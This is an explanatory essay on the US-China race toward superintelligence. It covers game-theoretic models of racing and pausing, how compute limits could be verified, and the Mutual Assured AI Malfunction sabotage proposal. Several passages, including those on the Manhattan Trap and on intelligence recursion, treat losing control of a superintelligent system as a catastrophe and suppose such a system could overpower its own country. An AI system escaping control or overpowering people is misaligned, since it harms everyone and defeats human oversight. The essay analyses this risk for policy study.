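The American and Chinese governments have found it easier to block a sale than to make a company produce what they want. The Pentagon couldn't get Claude on its own terms, and despite Beijing's support, Huawei's chips weren't good enough for DeepSeek to train R2. Neither government is publicly known to have ordered a company to stop training a frontier model, or to have taken over a leading laboratory. If Washington tried to take one over, the researchers could resign and join a competitor. Beijing could stop its researchers from going abroad, but that would give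 Chinese researchers in American laboratories another reason not to return.

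## Why rivals race: the game-theoretic models

A government that fears losing control of AI could slow its development, but many people argue that a country that did so would lose to its rival. In October 2025, for example, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give China an enormous advantage. It cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

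Researchers have tested this argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most describe the contest as one of two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes this structure to the popular argument for racing and disputes that argument. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side does best to race if the other races and to hold back if the other holds back. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone.

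Diplomacy is easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep an agreement to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it wants to break the agreement even if it expects the other to keep it.

### A worked example

Suppose two equally capable states both want superintelligence, and each can race or pause. A state that pauses waits until it can build the system safely, so it may still get there first. The numbers below are invented for illustration, though some resemble the settings that Roussel and colleagues use.

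Each state values a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 0. A catastrophe, such as permanent loss of control, is worth −C to both. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. If both states race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning.

The lone racer avoids catastrophe in 85% of its wins, which gives it 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. Catastrophe in the other 15% of its wins costs it 0.9 × 0.15 × C, or 0.135C. In the remaining 10% of cases its cautious rival wins, and it scores 0. The same method gives the other scores:

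| What happens | One state's expected score | If C = 1 | If C = 5 | If C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.325 | −4.075 |
| It races alone | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.63 | 0.09 | −3.285 |
| It pauses alone | 0.1 − 0.135C | −0.035 | −0.575 | −3.95 |

If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice when 0.765 − 0.135C is more than 0.5, so when C is below about 1.96. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when 0.425 − 0.15C is more than 0.1 − 0.135C, so when C is below about 21.7. The second limit is much higher because pausing alone cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, while it cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 10%.

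The two states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.96 and in a stag hunt when it is between 1.96 and 21.7. Above 21.7, each state is better off pausing whatever the other does.

In the stag hunt, whether a state should pause depends on how likely its rival is to pause too. The more the state fears catastrophe (the higher C is), the less confident it needs to be that the rival will pause. If C is 3, pausing is the better bet only if the rival is at least 67% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 38% if C is 5 and to 14% if C is 10.

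Now suppose losing is less bad because the loser keeps its independence and can buy the winner's medicines, so a safe loss scores 0.5. Each state gets 0.75 if both pause and 0.6375 − 0.15C if both race. A lone racer gets 0.815 − 0.135C, and a lone pauser gets 0.4825 − 0.135C. Once C passes about 0.48, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 10.3, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

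Both versions of the example depend on how far catastrophe falls below losing, divided by how far winning rises above losing. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when this ratio reaches 1.96, and stops being a stag hunt when it reaches 21.7. An official who thinks losing to China would be almost as bad as human extinction has a ratio near zero, and will want to race even if he accepts the 15% risk. A colleague who thinks the loser would be a bit poorer but still free has a high ratio, and could favour a pause while agreeing with him on every technical fact.

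If racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, the two limits would rise to about 7.9 and 75.

### Trading safety for speed

Roussel and colleagues call *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the first formal model of how competition for superintelligence reduces safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so the team whose capability minus safety is highest wins. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. A team scores 1 for its own safe win, 1 minus enmity for a rival's, and 0 for a disaster.

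Suppose two teams can see each other's capability, and enmity between them is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.4, for an expected score of almost 0.4. If it lets the leader win, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So the follower cuts its safety to overtake the leader, and the leader has to cut its own to prevent this.

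In general, if the leader's safety is s, its lead is d and enmity is e, the follower gets s − d by overtaking and s(1 − e) by accepting defeat. These are equal when s = d/e, so that is the leader's safety, up to a maximum of 1. In the example it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the teams were complete enemies, with an enmity of 1, the chance would be 80%.

Knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams are complete enemies and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If they can see each other's capability, average safety equals the average lead, which is one-third, and disaster follows 67% of the time. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows 50% of the time. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows the race is close can see that a small cut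 in safety will decide it, while a team that knows neither capability gains only a slightly better chance of winning from the same cut.

These grim results depend a lot on how outcomes are scored. Complete enemies treat disaster as no worse than defeat, so their ratio, as defined in the worked example, is zero, and they would race in that example too.

### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be much worse than defeat and one state, the Frontrunner, to be ahead of the other, the Laggard. If both race or both pause, the Frontrunner's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the amount of uncertainty. Racing while the other state pauses has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of lead. If the states are otherwise equal, one that races alone wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% when σ is 0.2.

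They sort the results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither state would do better by changing only its own choice:

| World | Equilibrium | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | States nearly equal, catastrophe not much feared |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause | States nearly equal, catastrophe feared more |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, Laggard races | Large lead, catastrophe not feared enough by the Laggard |
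| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe feared greatly |

In Roussel and colleagues' model, if σ is 0.1 and the winner's advantage is 1, so that the loser has everything at stake, equal states move from Preemption to Trust when C reaches about 1.6 and to Safe Harmony at about 8.9. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, these thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 while the advantage stays at 1 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by racing when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how often the weaker state gets lucky.

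Subversion matters for export controls. If the Frontrunner has a lead of 0.3, with σ at 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1, it wins 95% of the time when both pause, and it prefers to pause even if the Laggard races. But the Laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing alone, and this is worth the risk until C reaches about 3.9. When the states were equal, a C of 1.6 was enough for both to be willing to pause. Chip controls that widen the American lead could therefore make it safer for Washington to slow down but harder to persuade Beijing to do the same.

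A large lead reduces the danger in this model even without an agreement. The Laggard wins 18% of the time and has a catastrophe in 15% of those cases, so the total risk is under 3%, compared with 15% if both states race.

### How one argument changes the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing, then change its scores as they go through their objections. They ask readers to focus on the order of the scores, not their exact size.

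| What happens | Supporters' view | Racing is riskier | Winning brings less | Cooperation brings more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| One side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One side holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of risks such as nuclear instability and rushed safety research. On its own, this change leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact. A state is still tempted to race because it scores 4 by racing alone and 3 if neither races. Some of the same risks would apply to a lone racer, so the two researchers could have lowered that score here too.

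Next, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring a decisive advantage. That makes racing alone and mutual restraint equally good, so racing is no longer always better. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation and perhaps deterrence would reduce the dangers further, and the game becomes a stag hunt. This last step is the weakest, because much of the extra value comes from agreements that states can check and enforce, and part of the dispute is whether rivals can reach such agreements.

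Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by starting first. They don't say whether a state should race if its rival certainly will. Dung also co-wrote Roussel's paper, so the two papers aren't independent support for the same conclusion.

### The Manhattan Trap

The race can be modeled as a stag hunt even if the winner would dominate. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

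If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power's deterrent, that power would have reason to attack a rival's project before it was finished, perhaps with a limited strike. The state leading the race could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to keep its project secret, but that is hard when the project needs huge data centres. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

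Loss of control would also be more likely, because progress fast enough to bring a decisive advantage would leave the winner's engineers very little time to learn to control each new system. If they lost control of a system that could overpower foreign armies, it could overpower their own country too.

Even if a democracy won the race and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it could seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive such a concentration of power, which weakens the case for racing to protect it.

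They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Another of their examples shows why a state might race anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would hold back.

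In that example, defeat is as bad as catastrophe, which would produce a prisoner's dilemma in the worked example above. Katzke and Futerman avoid the dilemma because mutual restraint in *The Manhattan Trap* means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody loses. In the worked example, one state still wins later even if both pause. If a lasting halt were possible there and worth 0.8 to each state, restraint would be the best reply to restraint even with C at zero.

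A government that mainly wants security might well value a halt that highly, but one that wants to dominate others, as the American action plan suggests Washington does, would value it less. The argument is also less useful against people who expect AI to bring only a moderate advantage, because they reject its first assumption, though they also have less reason to race at any cost.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

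In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make the most direct case that the contest is still a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of being first, where x is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c.

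A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff but subtracts c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game, specifically a stag hunt, if it is smaller.

In the worked example's first set of numbers, A is 1, B is 0 and x is 0.1, so the gain is 0.4. The lone racer's expected loss from catastrophe is 0.135(1 + C), which reaches 0.4 when C is 1.96. Racing therefore stops being tempting at the same point in both models, although RAND's title and that of *The Manhattan Trap* suggest opposite conclusions.

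Abraham and colleagues expect the prisoner's dilemma to last as long as governments believe that the gain is larger. As signs of competitive pressure, they cite the White House's action plan and Google co-founder Sergey Brin's call for his AI staff to work 60-hour weeks. Greater fear of catastrophe would not be enough to end the race either. In their model, both countries bear the full cost, c, as soon as either accelerates, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate gains nothing by holding back and will accelerate too, however large c is.

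Repeating the game gives countries a way to punish each other. Under a "grim trigger", both develop at the normal pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate from then on. Suppose the gain from accelerating is 0.4 and the cost is 0.2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma if it is played once. In each round before the breakthrough, the countries also earn money from ordinary AI: 0.1 each if neither accelerates, 0.05 each if both do, and 0.15 for a country that accelerates alone. By RAND's formula, the threat deters both from accelerating as long as the chance of a breakthrough in any one round is below 50%.

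So the threat of punishment weakens as the breakthrough gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to carry it out. It also depends on countries earning more before the breakthrough if neither accelerates than if both do, which AI investors may doubt. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time, including misuse and proliferation, and suggests that these could make cooperation possible.

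### When rivals can respond at once

After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down together, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when companies would do so voluntarily. Their model has two profit-seeking firms, and they suggest only that their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China.

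Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does. While the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each step it takes and shrink at a smaller rate β for each step its rival takes.

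The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which sums up how dangerous racing is over time:

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pace. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer racing. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. When the hazard is between these limits, both firms would be better off pacing together, but neither gains by slowing down alone, so each does whatever it expects the other to do.

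In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead gains by letting its rival catch up, provided the rival will then pace too. But if the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so the race continues even though the difference is only 1.5%.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less by waiting for it. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the limits in the example to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing also has to start early enough, because if safety research is too far behind, the leader would have to wait so long that it prefers to race forever.

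These firms don't face a prisoner's dilemma, because each sees at once if the other speeds up and can respond. If they start level and at the edge of what is safe, they can keep pacing whenever both prefer it to racing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, seeing a rival's position made disaster more likely, because teams chose their safety level once and couldn't respond if a rival cheated. The dilemma can return if firms hide their progress for long enough.

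Governments may find pacing hard to accept because the leader has to let the follower catch up. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they may take a risk that everyone else would reject. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would find pacing worthwhile at a lower level of risk, unless it feared defeat far more than a company fears losing market share.

### Two players, known scores and one finish line

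Most of these models have two players who each make a single decision, but real governments can't always get their own companies to follow their decisions. American presidents also face an election every four years, as Roussel and colleagues point out. A president might enjoy the economic gains from racing and leave most of the risk to a successor. A company that wins the race would keep much of the profit, but the harm from a catastrophe would fall on the whole world.

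There are also more than two competitors. If five laboratories each have an 80% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 33%.

The players in most of the models also know each other's scores. Suppose instead that in the first version of the worked example Washington puts C at 5 and Beijing puts it at 1. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington would like both to pause, but its best reply is to race too. Both also race if Beijing puts C at 5 but Washington wrongly believes that Beijing puts it at 1, so one side's mistake about the other's fears is enough to start the race.

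The race may also continue after one state wins, because a state that comes second could still build its own system later. If both systems were rushed, and each had an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 28%. Both a state that paused alone and a state that won would then face more danger than the worked example suggests.

Copying makes winning less valuable. Abraham and colleagues accept that the second country might do better than the first, by learning from its work without paying for all the failed experiments. B would then be larger than A, and neither country would gain by accelerating. Chinese laboratories have previously caught up within months, though even that could be too slow if AI were improving itself. If Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than having it first, the winner's advantage is small in any case.

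### How much governments fear a catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are coming to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they used to, which would move the world towards a stable pause. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

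Much of this evidence is old, and it includes a reporting requirement that Biden introduced and Trump cancelled. Polls of this kind also mostly measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, whereas C measures how much worse, if at all, a catastrophe would be than losing to China.

More recent signs come from the industry. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call, and that more than 1,300 people signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for an international slowdown. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. In the worked example, an American president who put C at 5 would pause only if he thought Beijing was at least 38% likely to pause too, and to judge that likelihood he would have to know what China's leaders fear.

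## Why a bargain is hard to keep, and the threat of sabotage

Suppose each government somehow learned that the other feared losing control of AI enough to prefer a joint pause. They could sign an agreement within weeks, but each would still have to check whether the other was obeying it. Each would also worry about what the other's next leader would do.

### Progress that a rival can't see

AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh's main model assumes that firms respond to each other immediately, but they also work out what happens when there is a delay, which they call the deployment lag. If two firms agree to advance only as fast as safety research, either one can secretly race for the length of the lag before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but it can't catch up because both firms are now moving at the same top speed.

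The cheat's lasting lead is the lag multiplied by 1 − g, where g is the speed of safety research and the top speed is 1. Take the values from the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9), with a discount rate of 3 on future profits. Assume also, to keep the sums simple, that the hazard is the same however far a model has outrun safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results:

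| Lag | Cheat's lasting lead | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

The units of time are abstract and don't convert into months. But the rules for profits and danger are the same in every row, so a longer delay alone is enough to break the deal.

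A maximum lag like this exists only when the hazard is moderate. The firms race at low hazard no matter how short the lag is, while pacing can last at any lag if the hazard is high enough. At moderate hazard, even a very short lag doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms will still race if each expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the lag by reporting on AI systems before their release. But in their model, a hidden system brings its owner no benefit and endangers nobody until the owner deploys it. A real laboratory could use the hidden system to help build the next one, so cheating might bring benefits sooner than the table suggests. A government that builds a system for its spies may also never release it.

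Seeing a rival's progress can also make a race worse, as *Racing to the Precipice* found. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies that result by adding luck to the race. In its model, a state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives the stronger state a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10.

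When two states learn each other's capability, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are nearly level and both cut safety to win. Openness usually reduces the risk of disaster compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability, and raises it only when the race is very decisive.

Ignorance of a rival's progress can also be dangerous. American leaders hurried the atomic bomb partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. If a race for superintelligence would be very decisive, inspectors might do best to report only whether each state had kept to a limit, not how good its models were.

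### What inspectors could check

It is easier to check how much computing power a state uses than what its AI can do. Suppose the two governments banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations unless both agreed to it. A hundred thousand H100 chips could reach that limit in 29 days.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a state owns | Chips missing from the records | Where the data centres are and how big |
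| Watching power use and cooling | Whether a large site is running | What it is computing, and small sites | Little that satellites don't already show |
| Records kept on chips | What declared chips have done | Undeclared chips | The size of models and how developers train them |
| Visits | Whether a site matches its declaration | Undeclared sites | Designs, and perhaps the models themselves |

Advanced chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few companies make them. Chips already sold are much harder to count. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number smuggled into China would be enough to build thirteen clusters, each of which could break the limit within a month.

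A cluster of a hundred thousand H100 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, including the power for cooling and other equipment, though newer chips would need less power for the same work. Satellites can spot such a site by its cooling equipment, but a data centre training a model looks much like one answering customers' questions. A cheat could also spread a training run over ten sites of about 14 megawatts each, though sending data between them would slow the training.

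In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors its account of the run, and they would repeat a short stretch to see whether they got the same result. They would need to examine only a few chips. If someone used 1% of a country's declared chips for a banned run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The sample would not include chips that the state had not declared, however.

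Location checks might help find chips that have left a declared site. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists them among the methods states could pursue. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a nearby server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second came from less than 150 kilometres away.

These features work only if the owner can't tamper with the chip and trusts its maker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that its H20 chips contained backdoors, which the company denied.

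Visits would reveal more than the other methods, including more sensitive information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing the secrets behind it. Nuclear-safety cooperation raised a similar worry. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China. For the more complex technologies, the two sides had to work closely together and have considerable trust in each other, because each risked exposing sensitive information.

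Software might avoid this problem by examining the secret material and reporting to inspectors only whether the site had followed the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja think early work on AI-assisted inspections is promising. The AI Frontiers essay objects that such tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Each side would also have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden anything in the software.

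The timing of visits also matters. Inspectors who come every three months might arrive two months after a banned training run has ended, when the developer has already copied the finished model elsewhere.

Finally, a fixed limit on computing power gets looser as developers learn to do more with less. Moonshot could have trained seventeen models like Kimi K2.5 with a total of 10²⁶ calculations. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, adds that a finished model can gain abilities when developers train it further or give it better tools. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, reopening the whole bargain each time.

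### New leaders and lost leads

Even a perfect inspection system would show each government only that the other was keeping to the agreement today, not whether it would do so next year. In 2015 the Obama administration and five other powers reached an agreement with Iran to limit its nuclear programme. Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

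A formal treaty would carry more weight, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president can also leave a treaty by giving notice, as George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. China's leaders change less often, but no Chinese court or opposition party could hold Xi or his successor to a promise.

Winning the race would also change what a state wanted. A state might sincerely promise beforehand not to use superintelligence to dominate others, but nobody could make it keep its word once it had won. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that American assurances would not reassure Russia, for example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this problem makes a preventive war plausible, because a state that can't rely on its rival's promise has a reason to attack while it still can.

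The leading state also worries that a pause would shrink its lead. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and both countries pause for a year. If Chinese companies spend that year studying American methods and narrow the gap by half a month each month, the lead will be down to two months when the pause ends. The president would then restart from a nearly level position, where, according to models of racing, the temptation to cut safety is strongest.

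Negotiators could make a pause easy to reverse, for example by letting companies keep all their chips and staff and having the agreement lapse every six months unless both governments renewed it. That would reassure a president who was afraid of losing the lead, but it would alarm Beijing, because a country that can restart within a day can also cheat that quickly. Scrapping the chips would be a much more convincing commitment, but it would be much harder to accept because it would be difficult to reverse.

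### Who gains more

An agreement that benefits both states can still fail if it benefits one of them more. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much it minds the difference. Suppose a joint pause is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, which has less of a lead to give up. Washington accepts if k is zero but refuses if k is more than 1.5, even though the deal would leave both countries better off. Beijing could win Washington's agreement by giving it 1 of its 5 units, perhaps through guaranteed supplies of rare earths, so that each side gained 4.

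An equally neat solution would be hard to find for computing power, because each government could choose a principle of fairness that favoured it. The United States has more than 30 million H100-equivalents, and China can use about 4.6 million. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American advantage. An equal cap of 4.6 million would make American companies switch off about 85% of their chips. If both countries halved their totals, the ratio would stay the same but the gap would shrink from about 25 million to 13 million.

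How much a state minds a gap probably depends on what its rival could do with the advantage. The United States and China traded with each other for decades while China's economy grew much faster, so concern about relative gains doesn't always prevent cooperation. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that this concern matters most when a state could use its gains to attack, which is what governments fear about superintelligence.

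Sharing the benefits would make losing less bad. Roussel and colleagues count both hostility and spill-over benefits in their "winner's advantage", so a believable promise of cheap medicines for the loser would reduce that advantage. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and jointly limit the supply of chips to non-members. China would presumably want to know who would decide what counts as a fair share.

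### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If states can't rely on each other's promises, the threat of sabotage might still restrain them. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states would disable a rival's AI project rather than let that rival gain sole control of superintelligence.

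In their later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no great power would feel safe if a rival alone had superintelligence, whatever the rival promised. They also say that large AI projects are vulnerable because their data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain. They conclude that states have both a motive and the means for sabotage.

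Each state would watch for signs that a rival was bidding for dominance. The main sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which huge numbers of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. A state that detected one would warn its rival and take limited steps to show it was serious. If the rival carried on, the state would escalate, from covert disruption up to open attacks on data centres. In theory, a rival that expected this response would not make the bid.

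MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power deters by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting before a project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. That comparison leaves out the hardest part, which is that the United States and China, unlike Iran, could each respond with a nuclear strike.

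Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the threat of sabotage less dangerous by discussing their red lines in advance and building data centres far from cities. They also hope the threat would lead to inspections. A government has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres today, but it might accept them if the alternative were sabotage.

### Red lines, false alarms and delay

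MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. Among them, the deterring state must be able to see when its rival crosses a red line, and the harm it threatens must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. MIRI doubts that MAIM meets either condition.

Research is being automated gradually. By August 2026, Anthropic put the share of its research that Claude "leads" at 26%, and there is no obvious point between that and 100% at which another country should attack. A state could keep advancing in steps that are each too small to fight over.

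Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them by taking down the US power grid. But a grid failure would be obvious, whereas a laboratory could automate its research with few outward signs. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, to take months or years to produce superintelligence. That would leave time to respond, though MIRI thinks the process could move too fast for that.

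Spies would miss some real bids for dominance and raise false alarms about harmless projects. The AI Frontiers essay imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Suppose intelligence agencies correctly flag 90% of real bids and wrongly flag 5% of harmless projects, and one suspicious project in fifty is a real bid. Only about 27% of their alarms would then be genuine. Leaders who acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage harmless projects, but if they waited for better evidence, they might miss a real bid.

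MIRI also points out a circularity. The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ordinary spying can start the process and inspections can follow. That may be true, but the most dangerous time would then be the early years, when states had made their threats but couldn't yet see much of what their rivals were doing.

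Even well-aimed sabotage might only cause delay. If a project needs a year of uninterrupted work and a rival sets it back by two months every six months, it will still finish after 16 months. If both countries are delayed equally, neither falls behind the other. MIRI reports that American and Chinese teams in war games often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either. Disabling enough hardware is also difficult when many companies own it in many places.

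Three RAND researchers, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, doubt that a state would voluntarily stop its project, because stopping would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue, since that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. This reply is sensible, but it defends the more modest claim that sabotage could slow a race and make it less reckless.

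If delay isn't enough, a state would have to threaten things its rival values outside AI, which MIRI considers much more likely to lead to war. The AI Frontiers essay describes how fear of an attack could reinforce itself. Each side would expect the other to strike as soon as it gets close to superintelligence, so each would want to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race itself creates these dangers and that their proposals would reduce them.

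Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had named it. But they also want states to become more accepting of it. If sabotage were normal, an accidental fire at a data centre might look like an attack. They say the threat works even if a state doesn't know who disabled its project, but that state would badly need to know before it retaliated.

Some critics doubt that states will behave this way. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as clear red lines and reliable retaliation. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI's effect on deterrence. In April 2025 MIRI noted that governments hadn't yet gone beyond export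 controls to stop a rival's AI, perhaps because they didn't believe superintelligence was close.

MIRI would rather draw the red line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are far easier to detect than automated research. But a state would then have to threaten sabotage over equipment that also runs hospital software and online shops, and everyone would lose some of the benefits of better AI.

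### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it shows which policies are unlikely to work.

One lesson from arms control is to limit things that the other side can count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped missile launchers rather than warheads, because satellites could see silos but not what was inside a missile. They also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. A limit on large data centres would follow the same logic. Under a 1987 treaty, each country let the other's inspectors watch the gates of one of its missile plants for 13 years. Inspectors could watch the gates of chip factories too, but most of the chips that American companies use come from Taiwan, so Washington and Taipei would both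 have to agree to let Chinese officials in.

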